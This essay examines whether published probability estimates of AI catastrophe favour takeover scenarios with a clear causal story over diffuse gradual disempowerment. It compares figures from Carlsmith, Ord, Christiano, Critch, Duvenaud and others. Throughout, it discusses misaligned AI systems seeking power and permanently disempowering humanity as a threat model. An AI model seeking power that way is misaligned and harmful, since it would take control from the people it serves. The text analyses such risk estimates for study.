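# Whether probability estimates of AI catastrophe favour risks with a clear causal story

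## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

Researchers have described two very different ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could permanently harm humanity. In a *takeover*, a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, gains control of the world against human wishes. In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without any AI seizing power. Companies hand tasks and then decisions to AI because it does them better and more cheaply, states come to depend on taxes on AI profits instead of taxes on wages, and people slowly stop mattering to the economy and government that are nominally theirs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) works out this possibility in detail.

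A takeover looks much easier to put a number on than gradual disempowerment. It has an actor, an order of events and a recognisable end. A forecaster can use *decomposition*, which means splitting the takeover into premises (someone builds a capable enough system, the system seeks power, people fail to stop it), giving each a probability conditional on the ones before, and multiplying. Joseph Carlsmith used six premises in his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* and arrived at roughly 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. Gradual disempowerment has no single actor behind it, few of its steps are indispensable, and any date for its arrival depends on what one decides to count as disempowerment.

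An AI takeover is a *crisp scenario*, a route to catastrophe with an identifiable cause, a sequence of steps and a recognisable event at the end. Gradual disempowerment is a *diffuse risk*, a harm that builds up through many interacting causes and can't be traced to a single actor, step or date. If people choose which risks to put numbers on by how easy they are to estimate, published probabilities of AI catastrophe will favour crisp scenarios, whether or not those are more likely.

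The line between risks with a clear causal story and diffuse risks is not sharp. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event, but also lays it out as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, displaces workers and leaves people unable to afford what they need to survive. The same danger can therefore seem diffuse or clear depending on how it is described. This makes risks harder to sort, but it also lets an experimenter vary the description and measure whether probability estimates change.

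### What the numbers mean

There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so a published estimate is a person's degree of belief that some outcome will happen within some period, or a summary of several people's beliefs. The informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is *p(doom)*, but people who use the term have never agreed on a definition of the outcome. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), no standard method exists for arriving at the figure, and "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation. The *headline figure* is the single probability that people quote from a report, survey or interview, and they can easily leave out its definition.

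Some estimators ask about human extinction, and organisers of forecasting tournaments have also asked about the death of more than 10% of the world's people within a few years. Others ask about *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. That includes permanent disempowerment even if nobody dies, which the 10% threshold would miss. An engineered pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would meet the threshold, but it would not be existential if humanity fully recovered. Two people who agreed about everything to come could therefore publish very different numbers because they used different definitions.

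Tournament organisers have a practical reason to ask about deaths, because their questions need *resolution criteria*, the rules that decide whether a forecast event has happened. *Superforecasters*, people with top records in short-range forecasting tournaments, earned those records on questions that somebody could settle. Kulveit and colleagues admit that questions about disempowerment would be hard to settle. Many of the systems they would like to measure have no outside reference point, and an economy might grow strongly even while humans were losing control of it.

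*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers notation that makes the problem plain. Let C be a specified AI catastrophe, with its period and circumstances spelled out, and let E be an existential outcome. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

P(E and C) equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome given the catastrophe C. P(E and not C) covers the futures in which people permanently lose their agency through gradual institutional change, without such a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts C at 10% and Q at 50%, and would put the gradual route at 4% if asked. If they think only about C, they will publish an estimate of 5% for E, although their own beliefs imply 9%.

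### Where the suspicion comes from

The idea that good stories distort judgements about the end of the world predates the current debate. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) supposed that films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, leading them to overestimate scenarios that make for a good story. He called this *good-story bias* and argued that people should correct for it by raising their credence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. His example of a boring scenario was humankind suddenly going extinct, without warning and without a successor. On his account, it is boring because there is no fight. His correction would therefore lower the probability of a war against robots, but might raise the probability of a swift and silent takeover as readily as that of gradual disempowerment. He offered the bias as a supposition, and judged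 the data on how people misestimate risks to be ambiguous.

Bostrom's paper also has early examples of the *catch-all category*, an "other" or "unforeseen" option that covers whatever the named scenarios leave out. He sorted existential risks into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life goes on but never reaches its potential), shrieks (an advanced civilisation realises only a narrow band of what was possible) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation gradually loses what we value), and he included "something unforeseen" in the list of scenarios for each. He found bangs conceptually easy to understand. He found one of the whimpers, the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition, more complicated than almost anything else he discussed. He judged that putting the probability of existential disaster below 25% would be misguided, but he did not divide that probability among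 the four categories.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, wrote about policy, not probability. They objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it. They wanted to add a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts. Their example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped to bring on the war and widen it, although the trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. In such a situation, changing one agent's behaviour may barely change the risk. With an avalanche, they suggest, it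 may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. This matters for probability estimates too, because breaking a risk into steps works most naturally for triggering events. Structural conditions enter the estimate, if at all, as a vague influence on every premise at once.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, applied a similar distinction to existential risk. On the decisive hypothesis, the danger comes from abrupt, large-scale events that end humanity or its prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. She illustrates this with a world of 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and lost rights aggravate one another. She also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a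 single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that add up to something bad. Read strictly, this definition excludes accumulative risks before anyone assigns a probability. Kasirzadeh gives no probability herself and doubts that numbers can robustly capture such a many-sided threat. Her scenario still ends in a collapse, so it is more clearly defined than the one Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

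Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual catastrophe that requires no triggering event or disobedient AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century and consumer spending about 70%, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. People influence these systems openly, by voting and buying, and also without noticing, because the systems need their labour and thinking. Once AI supplies both, these two kinds of control weaken. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others. Firms that have grown rich from automation, for example, can spend the money on influencing law and public opinion. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues class as an existential catastrophe. They call the risk substantial but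 give no probability of their own.

### Omission, inflation and attention

The complaint that probability estimates favour clear stories bundles together three claims, any of which could be true while the others were false.

*Omission* is the claim that diffuse risks get no number, or fall outside the definition of the outcome. If it is right, published estimates should give separate figures for takeover far more often than for gradual disempowerment, and should either exclude slow losses by definition or include them in a catch-all category. The comparison with takeover is essential because most writing on catastrophic AI risk contains no numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes this work as primarily qualitative, with even the structure of the scenarios in dispute. A missing figure for disempowerment therefore means little if takeover usually lacks one too. The claim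 would be wrong if most estimators defined their outcome broadly enough to include slow losses and, when they broke down the total, estimated those losses separately. A few isolated figures refute only the extreme version, that nobody will ever give a number. For example, Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts an additional 50% on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that ends in extinction.

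*Inflation* means that a clear story raises the probability people give. The suspected mechanism is *availability*, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily instances or stories of it come to mind, which psychologists have studied in many experiments. Adding detail cannot make a scenario more probable, because "A and B" can never be likelier than A alone. If people still give a higher probability to a takeover described step by step than to a takeover by any route, the story has inflated their estimate. This gap would be weak evidence about published estimates unless it appeared among experienced forecasters and AI researchers. Equal or lower figures for the detailed version would count against inflation.

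A rise in someone's estimate after they hear a story is weaker evidence, because the story may have shown them a route to catastrophe they had not thought of, making the higher estimate an improvement. Breaking a scenario into premises can also lower its estimate, since each extra premise multiplies the total by a number less than one. A clearly described scenario might therefore be the only one with an estimate, and that estimate might still be too low.

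Another claim, *attention*, is that effort follows what has a number or a story. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that only tens work on many other risks. That fits the claim, but it would also fit if effort went where progress seemed possible. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that aligning a whole civilisation is, in relative terms, even more underinvested than preventing acute loss of control, and that it is far harder to make progress on.

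Climate change is a difficult case for the simple form of the attention claim, because it shows that a diffuse harm can attract a great deal of money. It is Kasirzadeh's own model of slow accumulation, yet 80,000 Hours reports that it receives over ten times the investment that goes to engineered pandemics, which the organisation considers potentially more destructive. A defender could reply that climate scientists have thermometers and emissions data, and that these measurements attracted the attention a story would otherwise have attracted. To settle the matter, we would need cases where a figure or a vivid scenario appeared first and effort moved afterwards, while the prospects for useful work stayed the same.

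### Perhaps crisp scenarios deserve the weight

None of this shows that lopsided numbers are mistaken numbers. Takeover may get more weight because it is more likely.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a case of this kind against both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that every feedback loop in their accounts makes matters worse, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He adds that a slide into powerlessness without serious opposition would be historically unusual, and concludes that the probability of these scenarios "appears limited". He gives no figure, and part of his case is only that the scenarios are unlikely to unfold exactly as written, which is true of any detailed scenario, including one about a takeover.

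The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* offers the guess that all humans losing power despite successful technical alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The author reasons that humans would still own the capital and could tax whatever AIs earned. The author also argues that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would have truthful AI advisers and every reason to cooperate, and that a slow danger leaves time to respond.

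These are good reasons, and they concern the world rather than how anyone tells the story. But the author calls the notes very rough, a couple of days' work, and grants that a version with mildly misaligned AI is distinct and worth some consideration. The factor of ten also depends on how outcomes are classified. If most people lose all influence through market competition while a small elite keeps its own, the author counts the result as concentration of power. This lowers the estimate for gradual disempowerment without making that future any less likely.

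Leaving out a risk can also be a considered judgement. Bostrom left the gradual loss of human fertility, the build-up of air pollution and the loss of biodiversity off his list of bangs because they seemed too unlikely to cause human extinction. He left off supernovae and supervolcanoes for the same reason, so he did not exclude the first three for being slow.

If scenarios with a clear causal story deserve the higher probabilities they get, people who examine diffuse risks closely should tend to give them low probabilities and be able to say why. If the difference comes from how the scenarios are described or how the probabilities are estimated, estimates for diffuse risks should rise once people are asked about them directly and with careful definitions. Neither pattern would settle the question alone, because people who choose to study a danger are often already worried about it. Some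 people who have examined diffuse risks also decline to give a number. 80,000 Hours' profile *Gradual disempowerment*, for example, contains no probability. Its writers feel "very uncertain" about how likely the various scenarios are, which doesn't mean they think them improbable.

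## What the published estimates cover

Counting the published estimates is one way to test the omission claim. Aird (2020), in *Database of existential risk estimates*, announced a public spreadsheet of such estimates and invited additions. By 20 May 2020 its main sheet had nine entries for AI. Five concern misaligned or superintelligent AI, four concern AI in general, and none is specifically about a gradual route to catastrophe. Toby Ord does describe a gradual route, though, in *The Precipice* (2020), which supplied more of the spreadsheet's figures than any other work.

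### Ord's table and the risks without a line of their own

Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 1 in 6. Within that total he gives 1 in 10 to unaligned AI, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. He also has two catch-all categories. Unforeseen human-made risks get 1 in 30 and "other" human-made risks get 1 in 50. Their share of the total is

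(1/30 + 1/50) ÷ (1/6) ≈ 32%.

Ord's separate entries add up to about 19%, slightly more than his overall estimate of 1 in 6. His two catch-all categories make up 28% of that sum, and roughly 60% of what remains when unaligned AI is excluded. So Ord gave substantial probability to risks he couldn't describe. He estimates that an unforeseen human-made risk is 33 times as likely as nuclear war to destroy humanity's prospects.

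Diffuse risks aren't necessarily well covered. The "other" category combines dystopian scenarios with nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Dystopia, the closest of these to a diffuse risk, has no separate figure and can't account for more than 2%.

The gradual route through AI is harder to find in the estimates. Ord warns of "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over an ever larger share of power, but his table has a single line for AI, which he labels "unaligned". The slide might be included in that line's 10%, in a catch-all category, or nowhere. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained the 10% as a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century, times a 20% chance that we don't come through the transition in charge of our future. The slide would also leave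 people no longer in charge of their future, so on this reading the 10% includes it. In the book, however, he concentrates on an AI seizing control, because he considers that the most plausible existential risk from AI. He also allows that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so even a fairly large probability for the slide could fall within his margin of error.

Five years earlier, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, had openly left diffuse risks out of their estimates. They listed dangers that could end civilisation and took the list to two expert workshops, where participants removed nothing and added global system collapse. Aird's spreadsheet has Pamlin and Armstrong's probabilities for ten of the twelve risks over the next hundred years, including 0.00013% for a major asteroid impact, 0 to 10% for AI, and even 0.5%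 for a catch-all category that covers physics experiments and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. They gave no number for global system collapse or bad global governance because they believed nobody could quantify those probabilities.

They did estimate the probability of one slow, many-sided harm, ecological catastrophe. They put it at 0.5%, a hundred times their figure for nuclear war. They called all these numbers placeholders, so the ratio deserves little trust. Still, it is an early sign that a diffuse risk can get a high probability once someone agrees to estimate it.

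### Estimators who number more than takeover

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, answered several versions of the question at once in April 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces his figures. He put AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for the systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems go on to build. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive war or terrorism. His broadest outcome was that humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years, and he gave it 46%:

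22% (takeover) + 9% (other mass death) + 15% (some other way) = 46%.

His examples of "some other way" are that we drive ourselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments. So 24 of the 46 percentage points in his total, more than half, involve no takeover.

Christiano's definition is broad, but it covers only the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Kulveit's co-author Duvenaud told Wiblin that people might then live comfortably for a long time, disempowered but under little pressure. He expects the frightening phase later, when the machine economy has doubled often enough to run short of something basic, such as land or power, and people have to compete with it. Ten years could pass before anybody could call such a decline irreversible. The word "irreversibly" excludes other cases too. One reader of Christiano's figures pointed out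 that an immortal dictator kept in power by AI might rule for a very long time and still fall eventually, a future that is neither good nor irreversibly bad.

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, is the most explicit about the gradual route. He thinks there is an 85% chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI. He attributes 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. He attributes the other 50 to a process he calls industrial dehumanisation, in which companies automate mining, construction, manufacturing, freight and the other industries that machines need, until the machine economy can sustain itself. In this scenario, industries that serve only people, such as healthcare and farming, decline, and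 pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict eventually kills everyone. He expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate this willingly and to gain power from it until they die too.

The 50% falls entirely within futures in which nobody loses control at the start. Those make up 65% of his total, so he gives industrial dehumanisation 50/65, or about 77%, in any world that gets through the arrival of AGI. He dates most of the risk to between 2030 and 2040, and the deaths of the last survivors to between 2040 and 2050. He can give dates because his process, however many causes it has, ends in extinction, a recognisable event that many versions of gradual disempowerment lack.

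Critch also suggests a reason why such figures are scarce. He concluded around 2016 that people would neglect the dangers from many interacting AI systems even more than those from a single system, because the multi-system dangers are "harder to operationalize", meaning harder to define and test. His explanation closely fits the omission claim, but it is one researcher's account of his own field, in an essay that explains why he started a healthcare company to counter the danger.

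Duvenaud's 70–80% probability of doom by 2100 covers both sudden and gradual disempowerment, though it is often taken for a probability of gradual disempowerment alone. Wiblin asked him to divide the figure between the two, but he gave only a total. He defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed. He bases the number mostly on competition, which he expects to replace humans with something fitter and morally alien. But he thinks gradual disempowerment will most likely only partly happen before alignment fails or a much faster takeover occurs. A large part of his 70–80% may therefore come from futures that end in a takeover.

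His number also depends heavily on his values. Wiblin asked Duvenaud what his estimate would be if he thought a future full of competing, intelligent non-human beings was good. Without changing his forecast of events, Duvenaud lowered it to 5% or 10%, to cover the chance that a stable ruling power locks in bad values.

The clearest comparison comes from a LessWrong commenter who was arguing with a sceptic about gradual disempowerment. The commenter put "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy at about 40%, AI scheming at 20%, and direct takeover at perhaps 10% after precautions. The commenter's reasons are mostly about incentives. Developers already continue with work they consider dangerous because rivals would do it anyway, and governments have responded weakly to climate change despite detailed scientific advice.

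### Fifteen estimates side by side

An online list of p(doom) figures had 39 names by November 2026. The table below includes four more estimators from that list: Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Evan Hubinger, who has led alignment work at Anthropic; and Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist. The figures for Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and James Fodor, who wrote a critique of Ord's book, come from Aird's spreadsheet.

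| Estimator | Date | Outcome | Time limit | Mechanism named? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | Next 100 years | Yes, one route | 0.05% |
| Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI optimising against humans | None | Yes | about 5% |
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120 | Yes, misalignment | 10% |
| Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | Partly: AI or people turn it against humanity | 20% |
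| Christiano | 2023 | AI takeover | None, but nearly all within 10 years of powerful AI | Yes | 22% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | 10 years after powerful AI | Several, with a catch-all | 46% |
| Critch | 2024 | Extinction after loss of control of early AGI | Mostly before 2040 | Yes | 35% |
| Critch | 2024 | Extinction through industrial dehumanisation | Mostly by 2050 | Yes, gradual | 50% |
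| LessWrong commenter | 2025 or later | Direct takeover, after precautions | None | Yes | about 10% |
| LessWrong commenter | 2025 or later | Gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power, loss of democracy | None | Yes, gradual or political | about 40% |
| Duvenaud | 2025 | Destruction of almost everything he values | By 2100 | Competition, sudden or gradual | 70–80% |
| Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | No | 25% |
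| Hubinger | 2026 | Human extinction | Within a decade | No | over 10% |
| Aaronson | 2026 | Humans doom themselves, with AI as a cause | None | No, any route | 5–50% |
| Christiano | 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | Yes | about 10% |

Seven of the fifteen rows concern only takeover or misalignment, and Carlsmith's 5% would be an eighth. Two concern a gradual route, and the commenter's 40% also covers concentration of power. We would expect this imbalance if the omission claim were true.

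The remaining six rows are totals. Christiano, Duvenaud and Aaronson define the outcome broadly enough to include slow losses, and Amodei's wording could cover almost anything. Hubinger counts only extinction within a decade, which excludes a future where people survive but have no power. Bengio's estimate is based partly on the likelihood that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale, which leaves little room for harm that nobody intends.

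An estimate of total risk can also be defined broadly but consist mostly of one outcome. In August 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put the probability of doom at about 12% and of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. That leaves at most about three points for every other kind of doom, including later extinction, permanent dictatorship and gradual loss of control. In Christiano's 2023 figures, by contrast, futures in which most people are still alive after ten years make up 26 of the 46 points. Comparing 12% with 46% as answers to the same question hides this difference.

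### Fewer numbers or lower ones?

People who estimate both kinds of risk don't reliably give the diffuse one a lower probability, as they should tend to if clear stories inflated probabilities across the board. Critch gives the gradual route 50% and loss of control 35%. The LessWrong commenter gives the gradual route about four times the probability of takeover. Christiano gives "some other way" 15% and takeover 22%, though his non-takeover routes come out slightly ahead once his 9% for other mass death is added. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is far lower, with a guess of a tenth.

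Part of the gap between that guess and the commenter's factor of four comes from how the risks are grouped. While *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* counts concentration of power separately from gradual disempowerment, the commenter adds the two together and compares the sum with takeover. Two people could therefore agree about what will happen and still give very different ratios. The rest of the gap is a real disagreement about whether people who can see a danger coming, and who still own the capital, will manage to stop it.

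There is also a reasoned case for lower estimates of diffuse risks. One person who replied to Christiano's 2023 figures gave similar numbers for most things but was more sceptical of existential risks other than takeover, arguing that the world is robust and only active effort would derail it. An AI trying to seize power would be making that effort, but muddle and competition might not amount to one. Critch would answer that competition is a sustained effort, even if nobody directs it at human extinction.

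These comparisons are all weak evidence because the estimates are unstable. Christiano told readers to treat his as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. The gap between 15% and 22% is well within that variation. The commenter's fourfold gap and the other author's tenfold gap are probably too large to be explained this way, but they point in opposite directions. The individual estimates therefore support the claim that diffuse risks receive fewer probability estimates, but give little support to the claim that those estimates are lower.

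### What disappears when other people quote the figure

Fewer than ten of the 39 entries in the online list have a note that states an outcome, a deadline or a condition. Critch appears at 85% with no note, so a reader can't tell that the larger part of the figure is for a slow economic process. Duvenaud also appears at 85%, from an interview in April 2025, with nothing about what he means by doom. The list therefore gives almost no sign that researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, although two of its highest figures come from people who argue at length that it is a danger.

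The summary above Wiblin's interview changes Duvenaud's definition of doom. It describes doom as the destruction of "much of what humanity values", whereas Duvenaud said almost everything that *he* values. "Much" is a weaker condition than "almost everything", and the estimate shifts from 70–80% to 5–10% depending on whose values are meant.

Christiano's 2023 breakdown was soon reported as a single figure. On 3 May, less than a week after he published it, a headline in *The Independent* read "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". The online list also has him at 50%, but a footnote preserves the wording about an irreversibly messed-up future and the separate figures of about 20% for takeover and for extinction. Conversely, a researcher who read the breakdown had thought Christiano's number for an irreversibly messed-up future was closer to 20% than to 50%. The researcher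 also doubted that "AI risk" was the right name for the 46%, since most of it did not seem to come "from AI" on Christiano's view.

Christiano's warning in November 2026 is a more complicated case. He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he opened the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the accompanying definition, in which AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

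Several estimates followed within days. Constantin (2026) reported one in a headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced an interview with him by citing a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This figure covers only the capability, since a system able to overthrow a government might not do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised the message as a 50% chance of disaster if development continues as fast as possible. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) put the chance of a takeover within three years at nearly 50% if the laboratories take no proactive steps.

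These figures are compatible, since they differ in period, event and condition. Anyone listing a single number for Christiano would have to choose among them, and could pick one as low as 10% or as high as 50%. Conditions matter as much as definitions. In 2023 he put the probability of takeover by the AI systems that humans build at 15% overall, and at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. Ord's figures already allow for the efforts he expects people to make.

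The November headlines are also all about takeover, whereas a third of Christiano's 2023 total was for people going wrong in some other way. He may still worry about those other ways, since a lecturer with an urgent warning tends to lead with the urgent part, and a danger that might arrive next year makes a better headline than one that might take thirty years.

Writers can keep the definition by adding a clause. Torres, for example, quotes Ord's 1 in 10 as the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years, and adds that human extinction is one type of existential catastrophe. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed the methods behind such figures in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, and found that even people who study existential risk still frequently cite claims based on poor uses of those methods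 when sounder estimates exist.

### How the entries came to be there

The table's fifteen rows are not a representative sample of researchers' views. The table includes Critch, Duvenaud and the LessWrong commenter because they put numbers on wide or gradual outcomes, so it makes such numbers look more common than they are. The online list leans towards people who are asked for estimates in interviews, including a live streamer, two technology journalists and several chief executives. Aird warned on the cover sheet of a May 2023 version of the spreadsheet that the estimates were unlikely to be very independent, because many estimators had seen one another's figures or talked at length. The same is probably true of the small group that writes about gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and Duvenaud's paper quotes Critch's 50%, so Critch's and Duvenaud's estimates are not independent evidence of the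 same danger.

Publication also skews the published estimates, though it is hard to tell in which direction. Some researchers suspect that people with alarming estimates keep quiet for fear of sounding like cranks, which would make the public figures too low. Anonymous surveys of people in the field don't settle the matter, since some have come out above most of the individual figures and others have not. The effect could be stronger for gradual disempowerment than for takeover, because an estimator must defend an unfamiliar scenario as well as an alarming number.

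The worst gap in the published estimates is the absence of people who have given no number, such as Kulveit and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and the writers at 80,000 Hours. People who consider gradual disempowerment negligible are also missing, since hardly anyone publishes an essay to assign half a percent to a danger few others have estimated. Most of the remaining figures come from people worried enough to work one out. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is a rare case that examines the scenario closely and gives a low estimate.

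## Multiplying premises: what the method counts and what it leaves out

Few of these estimates come with a full account of how they were reached. Carlsmith (2021) gives one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the full version of the draft mentioned earlier, so his report is the best place to see how a story about AI is converted into a probability. He considers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. He calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

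### Six premises

Carlsmith asks whether each premise will come true by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Does gradual disempowerment need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Partly: it needs AI that can replace people, but not AI that plans for power |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Partly, for the same reason |
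| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | No |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 13.5% | No |
| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | No: people lose power by another process |
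| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Yes |

The 65% for the first premise comes from Carlsmith's forecast of AI progress, which drew on work by colleagues at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where he worked. He left a 20% chance that the second was false because companies might get the same work done with collections of specialised systems that don't amount to a planning agent. He found the third hard to judge. He expected perfect alignment to be very difficult, but the premise covers only how systems behave in situations they actually encounter, and developers would have tests, regulators and lawsuits to keep them careful.

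A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to alarm people before damage reached that scale, and he thought the world might get the problem under control even afterwards, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%. He admitted he had not thought much about the sixth.

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that break one of the premises, such as when somebody builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% without replacing the six numbers. Raising only the first two estimates could account for a rise of that size. A reader who thinks that APS systems are clearly coming, and that companies clearly want them, can set both to 100% and get 9.9% without changing Carlsmith's other four numbers.

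In the discussion under his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Joseph Carlsmith explained that low and high values for the premises gave an overall probability from 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

### Where the other 95% goes

The calculation excludes every future in which a premise fails. By Carlsmith's estimates, nobody can build APS systems by 2070 in 35% of futures. In another 13%, people can build them but have no strong reason to. In 31%, people have the ability and the reason, but keeping the systems from seeking power isn't especially hard. Most of the remaining futures are excluded because the systems do limited damage or because people contain them in time.

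The 13% and the 31% together make up 44% of all futures. In these futures, highly capable AI is feasible but the particular danger Carlsmith describes doesn't arise. He expects simpler systems to play a key role in the economy even where nobody wants APS systems. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require disobedient AI, so it could still run to completion. The calculation assigns all these futures zero risk. If one in ten of them ended in gradual disempowerment (a made-up proportion), that would add 4.4 percentage points to a total of 5.1%.

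Carlsmith says in a footnote that he leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as those in which AI empowers the wrong people. He calls the probability he gets by multiplying his premises a lower bound even for power-seeking catastrophes, although he doubts that his premises miss more than about half of that risk. He also asked readers of the draft for scenarios he had missed, but excluded in advance any that misaligned, power-seeking AI didn't drive.

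Carlsmith's premises cover some gradual catastrophes involving many actors. The fifth premise concerns the combined power-seeking of many systems, so no single AI has to take over, and Carlsmith notes that misaligned systems might gain much of their power peacefully, by selling things people want. But the premises exclude catastrophes in which the AI systems are doing what their owners ask.

Readers of Carlsmith's draft noticed that his estimate covered only misaligned AI. One commenter pointed out that ten of the eleven mechanisms by which he thought an AI might gain power would work just as well for a small group of power-hungry people. Another warned that defining misaligned AI narrowly can lower its estimated risk by moving dangers into AI risk in general, and asked for an estimate of total AI risk as well. A third nevertheless put both Carlsmith and 80,000 Hours at about 3% for "AI risk",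 although 80,000 Hours had given a range of 1% to 10% in 2017 for any severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century.

Later estimators mostly reused Carlsmith's premises. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Alex Bates searched two online forums for any model that laid out the steps to an AI catastrophe and gave them probabilities. He found eleven: Carlsmith's report and ten reviews whose writers had put their own numbers on his steps. Bates asked forum members for others, and they knew of none. Later, Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, had its forecasters examine the report. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The panel forecast his premises, as well as the arrival of AGI and the probability of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI.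 The premises received a great deal of scrutiny, but nearly all of it was about how likely each step was, and it didn't produce a second chain of steps for a different kind of catastrophe.

Bates's essay also shows how an estimate for one route to catastrophe becomes an estimate for all of them. Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, about a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed AGI had been invented and set no deadline. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied them, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of these results, a kind of average that small values pull down sharply.

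The geometric mean is a poor guide to the danger even on this route. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 40%, the probability of catastrophe is about 20%, but the geometric mean is 2%. Drawing the estimate for each step from a different person also treats the answers as unrelated, although someone who expects alignment to be hard may well expect containment to be hard too. Bates acknowledged that the method handles such correlations poorly.

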